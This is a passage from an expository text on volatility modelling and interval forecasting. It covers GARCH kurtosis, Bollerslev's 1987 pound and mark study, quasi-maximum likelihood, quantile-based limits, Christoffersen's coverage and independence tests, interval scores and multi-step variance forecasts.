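The average of a squared quantity is never less than the square of its average, so the kurtosis is at least 3, and it equals 3 only if the variance is constant. In the two-regime example, E(σ⁴) is (0.0625 + 3.0625)/2 = 1.5625 and the kurtosis is 4.7, although every shock is Gaussian. The extra values near zero come from the calm dates and the extreme values from the turbulent ones. *Modeling Volatility Dynamics* (Diebold and Lopez, 1995) explains the heavy tails of GARCH processes in the same way.

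For ARCH(1) Engle derived the fourth moment exactly. The steps below follow Kushnarev (2025), in *25 Spring 439/639 TSA*, a set of lecture notes. Substituting σ²(t) = ω + αe²(t−1) gives

E(e⁴) = 3[ω² + 2ωαE(e²) + α²E(e⁴)].

The moments are the same at every date, so E(e⁴) appears on both sides. Putting in E(e²) = ω/(1 − α) and solving,

E(e⁴) = 3ω²(1 + α) / [(1 − α)(1 − 3α²)].

Dividing by the squared variance, ω²/(1 − α)², leaves

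kurtosis = 3(1 − α²)/(1 − 3α²).

The kurtosis is 3.7 for α = 0.3 and 9 for α = 0.5. The fourth moment is finite only if 3α² is below 1, so α must be below 0.577. Engle's inflation equation spreads its weight over four lags, so this limit does not apply to it directly.

A forecaster who sees heavy tails in pooled residuals might therefore choose a larger multiplier when the real problem is in σ(t). The order of the residuals helps to distinguish the two causes. Independent heavy-tailed shocks leave the squared residuals uncorrelated, while persistent calm and turbulent spells produce the correlation that Engle's test detects. If the variance switched at random from one date to the next, nobody could forecast the switches, and the mixture would be a heavy-tailed z. Some series, such as exchange rates, have both problems, so heavy tails remain after the variance has been modelled.

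### What an ARCH effect may stand for

Engle warned in 1982 that a significant ARCH test may indicate a missing variable or a structural change. In that case, he wrote, ARCH may still be a better approximation than a constant variance, but finding the variable or the change would be better. In his Nobel lecture he added that past squared errors help forecast volatility but are best not read as its causes.

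Boero and colleagues extended the British inflation data to 2006 and found no ARCH effect in any sample that started after 1980. They then allowed the average level of inflation to shift and estimated that it did so in 1972, 1980 and 1990. The ARCH effect disappeared within each of the four resulting periods. A model with shifts in both the mean and the variance, each constant between shifts, fitted better than ARCH on all three standard criteria. The form of the variance equation is also doubtful. Joyce (1995), in *Modelling UK Inflation Uncertainty*, a Bank of England working paper, found that uncertainty about inflation between 1950 and 1994 responded much more to "bad news" than to good. Engle's equation squares the errors and so treats both alike.

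The model with shifts describes the past better, but a forecaster does not know when the next shift will come. Boero and colleagues cite an experiment by Mitchell on forecasts by a British research institute, in which a fall in uncertainty in late 1993 could not have been detected until the end of 1996. The Bank of England had a similar difficulty. Its year-ahead errors from 1997 to 2002 had a standard deviation of 0.42 points, but the standard deviation behind its published forecasts was never closer to this than 0.48. At 0.48, r is 1.14 and a nominal 95% interval would cover 97.5%.

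Uncertainty can also rise suddenly after a long calm. British inflation surged in 2022, and *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) reports that the Bank of England's one-quarter-ahead forecast for the last quarter of that year was 13.1%. The outcome was 10.76%. After an error of that size, an ARCH equation widens its intervals in the next quarter, whereas a model with a fixed variance in each period keeps them narrow until someone detects the break.

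## The dollar against the pound and the mark, 1980–1985: heavy tails that remain after GARCH

Engle could show from 77 quarters of British inflation that the variance changed, but he could learn little about the shape of the shocks' distribution. Bollerslev's 1987 study had far more data, with 1,245 daily returns each for the British pound and the German mark against the dollar, from 1 March 1980 to 28 January 1985. A return is the change in the logarithm of the exchange rate from one trading day to the next.

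The model has a constant mean, a GARCH(1,1) variance and Student t shocks rescaled to variance 1. Bollerslev estimated 1/ν, the reciprocal of the degrees of freedom, together with the other parameters. Setting 1/ν to zero gives GARCH with Gaussian shocks, and setting the GARCH coefficients α and β to zero gives heavy-tailed returns with a constant variance. He could therefore test each explanation of heavy tails, changing variance or heavy-tailed shocks, while allowing for the other.

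| | Pound | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis of the returns | 4.81 | 4.21 |
| Kurtosis of the standardized residuals | 4.63 | 3.76 |
| Kurtosis implied by the fitted t | 4.45 | 3.61 |
| α | 0.057 | 0.095 |
| β | 0.921 | 0.881 |
| 1/ν (standard error) | 0.123 (0.024) | 0.072 (0.022) |
| Likelihood ratio against Gaussian shocks | 41.26 | 13.92 |
| Likelihood ratio against a constant variance | 65.21 | 101.77 |

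A likelihood ratio statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood from freeing the restricted parameters. With one free parameter, the usual 5% critical value is 3.84. That is too high here because Gaussian shocks correspond to 1/ν = 0, the lowest value 1/ν can take. In Bollerslev's simulations the correct value was about 2.7. The statistics for both currencies far exceed it, and the tests also reject a constant variance for both.

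### What GARCH removed and what it left

The variance equation removed the detectable volatility clustering but left the pound's heavy tails. A test for correlation in the squared returns over ten lags gave 74.79 for the pound and 133.08 for the mark, against a 5% critical value of 18.3. For the squared standardized residuals, the statistics fell to 8.60 and 9.51. The pound's kurtosis fell only from 4.81 in the returns to 4.63 in the standardized residuals. Gaussian data have a kurtosis of 3, and with this many observations their sample kurtosis has a standard error of about 0.14.

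The GARCH coefficients help to explain why so much was left. The moment calculation for ARCH(1) in the previous section extends to GARCH(1,1). If the standardized shocks have kurtosis κ, the returns have kurtosis

κ[1 − (α + β)²] / [1 − (α + β)² − (κ − 1)α²].

With Gaussian shocks (κ = 3), the pound's coefficients imply a kurtosis of 3.5, well below the 4.81 in the data. The mark's coefficients imply 4.8, above the 4.21 in the data. The mark's raw kurtosis alone therefore gives no reason to doubt Gaussian shocks. The evidence against them for the mark comes from the standardized residuals and the likelihood ratio.

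Unpredictable changes in variance also make the tails of z heavy (see the previous section). Bollerslev shows that a t shock is equivalent to a Gaussian shock whose variance has an unpredictable component, drawn anew each day from an inverted gamma distribution.

The same pattern appeared in five monthly American stock indices from 1947 to 1984. The estimates of 1/ν ranged from 0.129 to 0.161, or about six to eight degrees of freedom, and tests rejected Gaussian shocks at the 1% level for every index.

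### From the estimate to the interval

The pound's estimate of 0.123 for 1/ν corresponds to ν = 8.1. As in the calculated case, the forecaster has to rescale the t distribution to variance 1, here by multiplying the quantiles from printed tables by √(1 − 2/ν) = 0.868. The 97.5% quantile, 2.30, becomes a multiplier of 2.00, and the 99.5% quantile, 3.34, becomes 2.90.

| Nominal coverage | Gaussian | Pound, ν = 8.1 | Mark, ν = 13.9 |
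|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.28 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| 95% | 1.96 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| 99% | 2.58 | 2.90 | 2.76 |
| 99.9% | 3.29 | 4.34 | 3.84 |

Omitting the factor makes the intervals 15% too wide. The nominal 95% interval for the pound would then cover about 97% of outcomes, and outcomes would fall outside the 99% interval half as often as intended.

The 95% multiplier hardly changes, for the reason given in the calculated case, so the Gaussian 95% interval would cover 94.7% of outcomes for either currency. The Gaussian 99% interval would cover 98.2% for the pound and 98.5% for the mark. Over 1,245 days, a forecaster using the Gaussian 99% multiplier of 2.58 should expect about 22 misses for the pound instead of 12.

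The pound's long-run variance is 0.96 × 10⁻⁶/(1 − 0.057 − 0.921) = 43.6 × 10⁻⁶, a daily standard deviation of 0.66%. The mean return is −0.05%. On a day of average variance, the 99% interval extends 1.92 percentage points to each side of the mean with the t distribution and 1.70 with the Gaussian. After a shock of 2% in either direction, the standard deviation rises to 0.80% and the t interval's half-width to 2.32 points. The half-width would be 2.06 points with the Gaussian, and 1.92 with the t if the variance were held at its average.

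Uncertainty about ν has little effect on the 95% interval. When 1/ν varies by two standard errors on either side of its estimate, from 0.075 to 0.171, the 95% multiplier stays between 1.99 and 2.00. The 99% multiplier ranges from 2.77 to 3.04, so even the lower end is clearly above the normal value of 2.58.

All of this assumes that the fitted t distribution is correct. Bollerslev compared distributions by their fit to the whole sample and did not count how many returns such intervals would have contained.

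### Why a Gaussian likelihood can still estimate the variance

A forecaster who doubts the t distribution can do as McNeil and Frey did and estimate the mean and variance equations with a Gaussian likelihood. Econometricians call this quasi-maximum likelihood. Apart from a constant, the Gaussian log-likelihood of one observation is −½ times

ln v + (y − m)²/v,

where m and v are the mean and variance that a trial set of parameters gives for that date. If the true conditional mean and variance are μ and σ², the expected value of this expression is

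ln v + [σ² + (μ − m)²]/v.

The expected Gaussian loss is smallest at m = μ for any v. Setting its derivative with respect to v to zero then gives 1/v − σ²/v² = 0, so v = σ². The calculation uses only the mean and variance of y, so the result is the same whether the shock is Gaussian, heavy-tailed or skewed. In a long sample the estimates therefore approach the true parameter values, provided no other values produce the same means and variances.

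Bollerslev and Wooldridge (1992), in *Quasi-maximum likelihood estimation and inference in dynamic models with time-varying covariances*, established this property for a general class of models. Lee and Hansen (1994), in *Asymptotic Theory for the GARCH(1,1) Quasi-Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, worked out the conditions for the model with a constant mean and a GARCH(1,1) variance:

1. The mean and variance equations have the correct form.
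2. The standardized shock z has mean 0 and variance 1 given the past. It is also strictly stationary and ergodic, meaning that its distribution over time is stable and long averages converge.
3. Given the past, a moment of z of order slightly above 2 stays below a fixed bound.
4. The true α and β are positive and add up to less than 1.

Under these conditions the estimates converge to the true values. For the estimation errors to be approximately Gaussian in large samples, the fourth moment of z must also be bounded and the true parameters must not be on the edge of the permitted range. For α + β = 1, Lee and Hansen prove only that the likelihood has a local maximum that converges to the true values.

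The moment condition matters for the exchange rates. An earlier proof by Robin Lumsdaine required independent shocks with a symmetric, single-peaked density and a finite 32nd moment. A t distribution with 8.1 degrees of freedom has no finite moments beyond the eighth, so Lee and Hansen's theorem covers it but Lumsdaine's does not. With still heavier tails, the large-sample distribution of the coefficient estimates may not be Gaussian. *Finite-sample bootstrap inference in GARCH models with heavy-tailed innovations* (Luger, 2011) cites work by Peter Hall and Qiwei Yao in which the limit is a stable distribution with much heavier tails. Hall and Yao's confidence intervals for the GARCH coefficients were still inaccurate with 1,000 observations.

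Although the estimates converge, heavy tails make them less precise. The usual standard errors for the variance coefficients assume that z⁴ averages 3. The true standard errors are proportional to √(κ − 1), so at the pound's κ of 4.45 they are about 31% larger than the Gaussian formula gives. Bollerslev and Wooldridge supply a corrected formula. Bollerslev, Engle and Nelson (1994), in *ARCH Models*, report that the Gaussian method is nearly as precise as the exact likelihood when the shocks are symmetric, but may be much less precise when they are skewed.

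Condition 1 is the hardest to satisfy. Lee and Hansen call it "unsatisfactory", since most applied researchers regard the GARCH equation as an approximation.

These theorems justify the estimate of σ(t) but not the choice of multiplier. A forecaster who uses 2.58 because the likelihood was Gaussian is assuming that the standardized residuals are normal, which the estimation did not require.

### Choosing the multiplier

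Fitting a distribution, as Bollerslev's study does, uses the data most efficiently. Every residual contributes to the estimate of ν, which then determines the limits at every nominal level. If the shocks follow a t distribution, the standard error of the pound's 99% multiplier is only about 0.07.

The weakness is that the interval depends on the chosen family of distributions, even when the kurtosis is the same. A t with 6 degrees of freedom has a kurtosis of 6, and so does the double exponential, a member of the generalized error family that is also common for heavy-tailed shocks. Rescaled to variance 1, the t gives a 99% multiplier of 3.03 and the double exponential gives 3.26. A forecaster who assumed the t when the double exponential was true would have 98.6% coverage. Both distributions are also symmetric. Arasan, Chong and Zhang (2023), in *A comparative study of interval forecasting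 using GARCH models*, compared one-day intervals for five European and American stock indices and found that skewed distributions had better average interval scores than their symmetric counterparts.

Choosing the wrong distribution family can also affect σ(t). A t likelihood lacks the robustness of the Gaussian one, so if the shocks follow another distribution, its variance estimate may converge to the wrong scale.

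The second method takes the multipliers from the standardized residuals. The forecaster sorts the 1,245 values and reads off the 0.5% and 99.5% points for a 99% interval, or the 2.5% and 97.5% points for a 95% interval. This does not require assuming a family of distributions or symmetry. It also corrects a constant error in scale, because if σ(t) is always 10% too small, the standardized residuals and the multipliers taken from them are correspondingly too large. The method still assumes that z has the same distribution on every date.

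As with the bootstrap in the calculated case, the difficulty is that few observations lie in the tails. Of 1,245 residuals, about 31 lie beyond each limit of a 95% interval, but only about six lie beyond each limit of a 99% interval. With one year of daily data, roughly 250 residuals, about one would lie beyond each 99% limit. If the shocks follow the pound's fitted t, the standard error of each multiplier is 0.10 at 95% and 0.23 at 99%, where the Gaussian and t multipliers differ by only 0.32. The probability of a miss above the upper 99% limit should be 0.5%, but it varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points.

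Some compromises use more of the data. A forecaster who assumes symmetry can sort the absolute residuals, which puts 12 observations beyond the 99% limit and lowers the standard error to 0.16. Engle and Gloria González-Rivera estimate a smooth density from the residuals. McNeil and Frey fit a curve from extreme value theory to the tail alone. In *Interval Estimation of Value-at-Risk Based on GARCH Models with Heavy Tailed Innovations*, Chan, Deng and colleagues derive the large-sample distribution of an extreme quantile estimate, which gives forecasters a margin of error for the limit itself.

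### Modelling the limits directly

A third approach does not assume a common distribution for z. Clive Granger, Halbert White and Mark Kamstra proposed interval forecasts from ARCH-based quantile estimators in 1989. In *CAViaR*, Engle and Manganelli (2004) go further and model the quantile over time with its own equation. They object that a volatility model with a fixed multiplier forces extreme returns to follow the same process as all other returns.

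One of their specifications shows how the two approaches are related. Let d(t) be the distance from zero down to the lower limit:

d²(t) = b₁ + b₂d²(t−1) + b₃y²(t−1).

If the returns have mean zero and follow GARCH(1,1) with independent shocks, then d(t) = kσ(t) for a constant k, and the equation holds with b₁ = k²ω, b₂ = β and b₃ = k²α. Otherwise the coefficients can describe the tail alone. Another specification lets gains and losses move the limit by different amounts.

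The estimation uses quantile regression. For the p-quantile, each outcome above the limit costs p times its distance from the limit, and each outcome below costs 1 − p times its distance. Raising the limit slightly changes the expected cost at the rate

(1 − p)P(y below the limit) − pP(y above the limit) = P(y below the limit) − p.

The cost is therefore lowest when the probability of an outcome below the limit is exactly p. No density enters the calculation.

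Engle and Manganelli applied four such equations to daily returns on General Motors, IBM and the S&P 500 from April 1986 to April 1999. They estimated on the first 2,892 days and tested on the last 500. In the estimation sample, the shares of misses were close to the intended 1% and 5%, as the method ensures. In the test period, the 1% limits were missed between 6 and 9 times, depending on the series and the equation, when 5 misses were expected. The 5% limits were missed between 23 and 37 times, when 25 were expected. Nine misses at the 1% limit could be chance, but 37 at the 5% limit are about two and a half standard deviations too many. Engle and Manganelli attribute the S&P 500 results to a sudden burst of volatility that roughly coincided with the test period.

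In the paper's test for predictable misses, the equations that passed at the 1% level were different from those that passed at 5%. The paper takes this as a sign that the far tail follows its own process, but with 500 test days the evidence is suggestive at best.

Estimating each limit without assuming that the residuals share a common distribution makes the shortage of extreme data worse. In Bollerslev's sample, about six returns below the lower limit of the 99% interval would have to determine three or more coefficients. The upper limit would need a separate equation, so the two limits could also end up too close together or too far apart.

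| Method | What it assumes about the shape of the shocks | Observations beyond each 99% limit in 1,245 days | Standard error of the 99% multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Student t | A t shape, the same on every date | All residuals contribute | 0.07 |
| Quantiles of the residuals | Any shape, the same on every date | About 6 | 0.23 |
| Quantile equation | Any shape, which may change as the equation allows | About 6 | No fixed multiplier |

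For a 95% interval on these exchange rates, the three methods should give similar answers, and the residual quantiles are an easy way to check the other two. At 99% with five years of data, the precision of the fitted t is a strong reason to use it unless the residuals show that its shape is wrong.

### When the shape itself changes

Fitted distributions and residual quantiles both give the wrong coverage on individual dates if the shape of z's distribution changes over time. Suppose z always has variance 1, but it is Gaussian on half the dates and a t with 5 degrees of freedom on the other half, and the forecaster could tell which dates are which. The 99% multiplier from the pooled residuals is 2.81, which gives 99.5% coverage on the Gaussian dates and 98.5% on the t dates. Average coverage is 99%, as intended, but misses are three times as frequent on the t dates.

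The skewness of the residuals can change from date to date without changing the total number of misses. Suppose z is the exponential shock E − 1 from the calculated case on half the dates and its mirror image, 1 − E, on the other half. The pooled residuals are symmetric, with 2.5% and 97.5% points at −2.00 and 2.00. The interval between these points covers 95% on every date, but all the misses lie above it on the first kind of date and below it on the second.

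In 1994, Bruce Hansen published a model for this situation, the autoregressive conditional density model. It replaces the symmetric t with a skewed version that has one parameter for tail weight and one for asymmetry. Both parameters, like the variance, depend on past information, so the forecaster computes new quantiles for each date, and the interval can change in shape as well as width. Hansen applied the model to American interest rates and to the dollar's exchange rate with the Swiss franc, and found that letting the shape vary improved the in-sample fit significantly.

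Ayala, Blazsek and Escribano (2017), in *Dynamic Conditional Score Models with Time-Varying Location, Scale and Shape Parameters*, found using S&P 500 returns from 1950 to 2016 that models with a changing shape predicted better than models with a constant one, including GARCH with t shocks. Bollerslev's data cover only five years and contain about a dozen shocks per currency beyond the 99% limits, too few to learn much about how the tails change.

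A forecaster can easily miss such changes. Lee and Hansen allow the distribution of z to depend on the past, so in both examples the Gaussian method would still estimate the variance equation correctly. Because z² averages 1 on every date, the squared standardized residuals would be uncorrelated, so the model would pass the check that Bollerslev applied to the pound and the mark. Persistent changes in skewness would show up in the cubed residuals, and persistent changes in tail weight in their fourth powers, though a handful of extreme values dominates both.

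## Testing one-day exchange-rate intervals: Christoffersen's 1998 study

A count of misses would have been a useful check on Bollerslev's fitted distributions, but it ignores when the misses happen. From 1998, American regulators set some banks' capital partly by such a count. Each bank reported a daily value-at-risk, a loss it should exceed on only 1% of days. If it had more than four misses in 250 days, its capital multiplier rose above the minimum of 3. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, points out that four misses in a row would leave the multiplier at its minimum, while eight spread evenly over the year would raise it. If the probability of a miss is 1% each day, regardless of earlier misses, the probability of missing on four given days in a row is one in 100 million.

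Engle's count of outliers in British inflation had the same weakness, since the number was unremarkable even though the timing was unusual. Christoffersen objected that most of the literature assumed a constant variance, even where the data clearly contradicted it, and tested only average coverage. His framework tests the timing of the misses as well as their number.

### What a correct interval implies about its misses

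Let I(t) equal 1 if the outcome at time t misses its interval and 0 if the interval contains it, which is a hit. Let p be the intended miss rate, 0.05 for a 95% interval. Correct conditional coverage means that at every date

P[ I(t) = 1, given everything known at t−1 ] = p.

The forecaster knows the past misses, so the probability of a new miss must be p whatever their pattern. The misses are therefore independent, and the probability of any sequence of hits and misses is a product with a factor p for each miss and 1 − p for each hit.

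This argument does not depend on how the forecaster built the interval, so the same test applies to intervals from a GARCH model, a bootstrap or an expert's guess.

The converse does not hold. If the misses are independent with probability p, past misses cannot help predict the next one, but other information still might.

### Three likelihood ratio tests

**Coverage.** Paul Kupiec had proposed this test in 1995. With x misses in T forecasts and an observed miss rate π = x/T, the statistic is

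LR(coverage) = 2[ x ln(π/p) + (T − x) ln((1 − π)/(1 − p)) ].

The test statistic is zero when the miss rate is exactly p. If the interval is correct and T is large, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with 1 degree of freedom, so the test rejects at the 5% level when it exceeds 3.84.

**Independence.** Count the pairs of consecutive dates. Let n₀₀ be the number of hits that follow a hit, n₀₁ the misses that follow a hit, n₁₀ the hits that follow a miss and n₁₁ the misses that follow a miss. The miss rate after a hit is π₀ = n₀₁/(n₀₀ + n₀₁), and after a miss it is π₁ = n₁₁/(n₁₀ + n₁₁). The overall rate among these pairs is π = (n₀₁ + n₁₁)/(T − 1). The test compares the log-likelihood with two separate rates,

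ln L₁ = n₀₀ ln(1 − π₀) + n₀₁ ln π₀ + n₁₀ ln(1 − π₁) + n₁₁ ln π₁,

with the log-likelihood for a single rate,

ln L₀ = (n₀₀ + n₁₀) ln(1 − π) + (n₀₁ + n₁₁) ln π.

The statistic is LR(independence) = 2(ln L₁ − ln L₀), again with 1 degree of freedom. The intended rate p does not appear in it, so an interval that misses far too often can still pass the test.

**Both together.** The sum of the two statistics tests conditional coverage. It has 2 degrees of freedom and a 5% critical value of 5.99.

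### A worked example

A forecaster issues 500 daily 95% intervals. There are 25 misses, none on the first or last day, and 8 of them directly follow another miss. The other 17 follow a hit, and 17 misses are also followed by a hit. The 500 days form 499 consecutive pairs, so 499 − 17 − 17 − 8 = 457 of them are pairs of hits.

| | Next day a hit | Next day a miss | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a hit | 457 | 17 | 3.6% |
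| After a miss | 17 | 8 | 32% |

The miss rate is exactly 5%, so the coverage statistic is zero. Any number of misses from 17 to 35 would have passed.

In the independence test, ln L₁ is −88.94 and ln L₀ is −99.21, and twice the difference is 20.5. If the misses were independent, a value this large would occur in fewer than one in 100,000 samples. The joint statistic is also 20.5, far above the 5% critical value of 5.99.

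If misses were independent, we would expect only 1 or 2 of the 25 to follow another miss, and 4 would have been enough to reject independence. The interval should be wider on the day after a miss.

### Wrong variance or wrong shape

Christoffersen demonstrated the tests on exchange-rate forecasting procedures that risk managers were being advised to use. The two component tests help locate a fault in such a procedure. If the mean and variance are right at every date and only the assumed shape of the shock distribution is wrong, the misses are independent, but there may be too many or too few. If the variance changes but the forecaster treats it as constant, the misses cluster.

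Bollerslev's estimates for the pound imply shocks with 8.1 degrees of freedom. If a forecaster has the right GARCH variance but uses Gaussian multipliers for these shocks, the 95% interval should produce about 66 misses in 1,245 days instead of 62, which gives a coverage statistic of only 0.2. At 99%, the 22 misses calculated earlier give a statistic of 6.0, enough to reject correct coverage.

Too many misses at 99% can result from a standard deviation that is too small as well as from the wrong shape. If the shocks were Gaussian but the standard deviation were always 8% too small, coverage at 99% would also be 98.2%. But coverage at 95% would then be 92.8%, compared with 94.7% under the t, so testing both levels helps to separate the two explanations.

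Suppose the forecaster has the right t distribution but holds the pound's variance at its long-run level. If the true variance starts at that level and a 2% shock follows, the next day's probability of missing the 95% interval is about 9%, nearly double the intended 5% but far less than the 32% in the worked example. Clustering in real data may therefore be much harder to detect.

### Few misses, weak tests

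A 99% limit should produce only 2.5 misses in 250 days. Campbell reports Kupiec's calculation that if a bank's limit has a 3% miss rate instead of 1%, the coverage test detects this 65% of the time with one year of data and about 90% with two years.

The chi-squared approximation is also poor in samples this small. With 250 forecasts, a correct 99% limit has an 8% chance of no misses, and the coverage statistic is then 5.03, above the critical value of 3.84. In simulations by Lopez, the coverage test rejects a correct limit 9.5% of the time instead of 5%, while the joint test, with a critical value of 5.99, rejects it only 1.1% of the time.

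Lopez also measured how often the tests caught wrong models, using 250 one-day forecasts of a 1% lower limit and 1,000 simulated samples for each case. Two of his cases isolate a wrong shape and a wrong variance model:

| True process | Forecaster's model | Coverage test rejects | Joint test rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student t shocks (6 degrees of freedom), constant variance | Gaussian with the same variance | 10.8% | 11.2% |
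| Gaussian shocks, GARCH variance | Gaussian with the long-run variance | 21.4% | 25.4% |

Both errors usually escape detection, so a pass on one year of data is weak evidence in favour of a model.

With so few misses, the independence test can depend on a single pair of days. In one 250-day period of Lopez's detailed example, a model had three misses, two of them on consecutive days. The coverage statistic was 0.09, but the joint statistic was 5.52. If no two misses had been consecutive, the joint statistic would have been about 0.17.

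A 95% interval and a longer sample do not always solve the problem. In the earlier example of a series that is half calm and half turbulent, a constant interval of ±2.18 has 95% average coverage, but almost all its misses fall in the turbulent half. If 250 calm days precede 250 turbulent ones, a typical sample has 25 misses, of which two or three directly follow another miss. The independence test rejects only if at least four do, which happens in about one sample in five, although a plot of the misses would show the clustering at once.

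### Dependence that consecutive days do not reveal

Christoffersen's independence test uses only the previous date, so it can miss other patterns, such as the regular daily rise and fall of volatility within a trading day. Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, show that this pattern makes the test inappropriate for intraday data.

Suppose a forecaster issues hourly 95% intervals for an eight-hour trading day and ignores the higher volatility of the opening hour. Over 63 days there are 504 intervals and 25 misses, all in the opening hour, where the miss rate is 40%. But no miss directly follows another, so the independence statistic is only about 2.6 and the intervals pass the test.

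Clements and Taylor proposed a regression-based test and a modified version of Christoffersen's test that looks for dependence at the length of the cycle. They evaluated intervals from ordinary GARCH models and from GARCH models with a periodic variance for FTSE 100 futures returns, and the tests led to different conclusions.

Regression tests can include any information that the forecaster had. *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management* (2017) describes the version by Engle and Manganelli, the dynamic quantile test, which uses past misses and the forecast limit itself. The steps are:

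1. Subtract p from each I(t), which gives a series that should average zero whatever the past.
2. Regress it on a constant and the chosen variables by least squares.
3. Add up the squared fitted values and divide by p(1 − p). For a correct interval the result approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each coefficient including the constant.

In the hourly example, a regression on a constant and an indicator for the opening hour gives a test statistic of about 183, compared with a critical value of 5.99. The forecaster has to think of the right variable first, and each additional variable raises the critical value.

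Campbell describes a different approach, a 2004 test by Christoffersen and Denis Pelletier based on the time between misses. The wait for the next miss should not depend on how long it has already lasted. For a 95% interval, the average gap is 20 days and 5% of gaps should last one day. In the worked example, 8 of the 24 gaps lasted one day.

*Testing interval forecasts* (Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Madkour, 2011) counts the misses in blocks of, for example, 25 dates. For a correct 95% interval, each count follows a binomial distribution with mean 1.25 and variance 1.19. The test compares the moments of the observed counts with these values, so it can detect dependence between any two dates in the same block. In the calm-and-turbulent example, the counts would have the right mean but a variance of about 2.7. With 20 blocks, the test statistic would be about 17, and the critical value for a test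 on the first two moments is 5.99. The block test is likely to detect this failure, which the independence test usually misses.

### Testing every interval at once

A forecaster who states a full distribution has stated an interval at every nominal level. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, test all of them together with the probability integral transform. Let F be the forecast's cumulative distribution function for date t, which gives the probability of an outcome at or below each value. The transform is

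u(t) = F(y(t)),

so u(t) = 0.9 means that the forecast gave a 90% probability to an outcome no higher than the one that occurred. A miss of the equal-tailed 95% interval is a u(t) below 0.025 or above 0.975.

If the forecast distribution is right, then for any a between 0 and 1

P[ u(t) ≤ a ] = P[ y(t) ≤ F⁻¹(a) ] = a.

This holds at every date whatever has happened before, so the u values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and their histogram should be flat. Diebold and colleagues also examine the autocorrelations of u minus its average, and of the second, third and fourth powers of that difference. As with standardized residuals, correlation in the squares points to a change in the variance that the model leaves out, and correlation in the higher powers points to changing skewness or tail weight.

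Christoffersen tried the method on 8,000 simulated values from a GARCH process with Student t shocks, using the first half to estimate each model and the second half to test it.

| Forecast | Histogram of u | Correlation in the squares |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, constant variance | Hump in the middle, peaks at both ends | Strong |
| Distribution of all values in the first half | Almost flat | Strong |
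| Gaussian shocks, GARCH variance | Slight hump and peaks | None |
| Student t shocks, GARCH variance | Flat | None |

The hump and the peaks come from the extra central and extreme outcomes of a heavy-tailed distribution. A forecaster who always uses the distribution of the first half gets almost correct average coverage at every level, but the wrong interval on most dates.

Real data gave similar results. For 4,298 daily S&P 500 returns from 1979 to 1995, a Gaussian GARCH model estimated on earlier data removed the correlation but left a slight hump and peaks in the histogram. Student t shocks improved the histogram a little.

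A histogram is also more useful than a single rejection because it shows which part of the distribution is wrong. But it needs many observations, and with 100 forecasts the extreme bins would be nearly empty.

### Why coverage is not enough: the interval score

An interval forecast can pass all three tests and still be useless. Suppose a forecaster picks an interval at random each day, giving −1,000 to 1,000 with probability 95% and 1,000 to 1,001 otherwise. For a series with a standard deviation near 1, the misses are independent and occur 5% of the time. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) objects that Christoffersen's test does not measure how much information a forecast contains, and recommends against using it alone.

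The interval score, used earlier to compare variance models, adds the missing element. For limits l and u and an intended miss rate p, it is

S = (u − l) + (2/p) × (distance of the outcome outside the interval),

where the distance is zero for a hit. For the autoregression's 95% interval, 2.04 to 5.96, an outcome of 5 scores 3.92 and an outcome of 6.5 scores 3.92 + 40 × 0.54 = 25.5.

The factor 2/p makes the expected score lowest at the correct quantiles, for the same reason as in quantile regression. For a Gaussian outcome with standard deviation 1, the expected score is 4.68 with limits at ±1.96, 8.67 at ±1 and 6.03 at ±3.

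To compare forecasters with different information, let the outcome be y = s + z, where s and z are drawn independently each day from a standard Gaussian. One forecaster sees s in advance and another does not, so for the second the outcome has a standard deviation of √2.

| Forecaster | Coverage | Average width | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows s, states s ± 1.96 | 95% | 3.92 | 4.68 |
| Does not know s, states ±2.77 | 95% | 5.54 | 6.61 |
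| Draws lots | 95% | 1,900 | 3,900 |

All three have independent misses, so no test based on past misses can tell them apart.

Differences between real forecasts are usually much smaller. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) tried six ways of adjusting a pool of forecasts for the Australian dollar. The average 95% interval score changed by at most 3.4%, and no change was statistically significant.

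The score also assumes an equal-tailed interval. Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018), in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, give an example with a strongly skewed outcome and a nominal coverage of 75%. The shortest correct interval is 0.13 wide and has an expected score of 0.29. A shifted version of the equal-tailed interval is 0.19 wide and covers only 70%, but has a better expected score, 0.26. The shortest interval scores worse because it puts all its misses on one side, while the score rewards limits close to the 12.5% and 87.5% quantiles.

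Askanazi and colleagues describe the usual advice as choosing the shorter of two sets of intervals if each set misses at the correct rate and independently over time. When either set fails these conditions, the comparison depends on how much extra width a user would accept for better coverage, and they find no generally satisfactory rule for that. They recommend that forecasters publish whole distributions, which users can compare without knowing which quantiles the forecaster had in mind.

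## Exchange rates and returns several steps ahead

The discussion above applied Bollerslev's exchange-rate model and Christoffersen's tests to one-day intervals, but an importer who must pay in pounds in four weeks needs an interval for the exchange rate 20 trading days ahead. Under a GARCH model the forecaster knows tomorrow's variance, but the variance on later days depends on shocks that have not happened yet.

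### The variance k steps ahead

Let v(k) be the expected variance k steps ahead, given everything known today. The first value, v(1), is the known variance of the next period. For later periods the GARCH(1,1) equation is

σ²(t+k) = ω + αe²(t+k−1) + βσ²(t+k−1).

A squared shock has the same expected value as its variance, because z² averages 1. Taking expected values of both sides therefore gives

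v(k) = ω + (α + β)v(k−1).

The long-run variance V = ω/(1 − α − β) solves this equation when nothing changes from one step to the next. Subtracting V from both sides gives v(k) − V = (α + β)[v(k−1) − V], and repeating the step down to k = 1 gives

v(k) = V + (α + β)^(k−1) × [v(1) − V].

The gap between the current variance and the long-run variance shrinks by the factor α + β at each step. In Bollerslev's estimates for the pound, the factor is 0.978, so half the gap remains after about 31 trading days.

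The importer cares about the total change in the rate, which is the sum of the daily returns. Returns on different days are uncorrelated, so their variances add. Over n days the total has variance

nV + [v(1) − V] × [1 − (α + β)ⁿ]/[1 − (α + β)].

The table uses the estimates for the pound and starts just after a 2% shock on a day of average variance. The shock raises the daily standard deviation from 0.66% to 0.80%.

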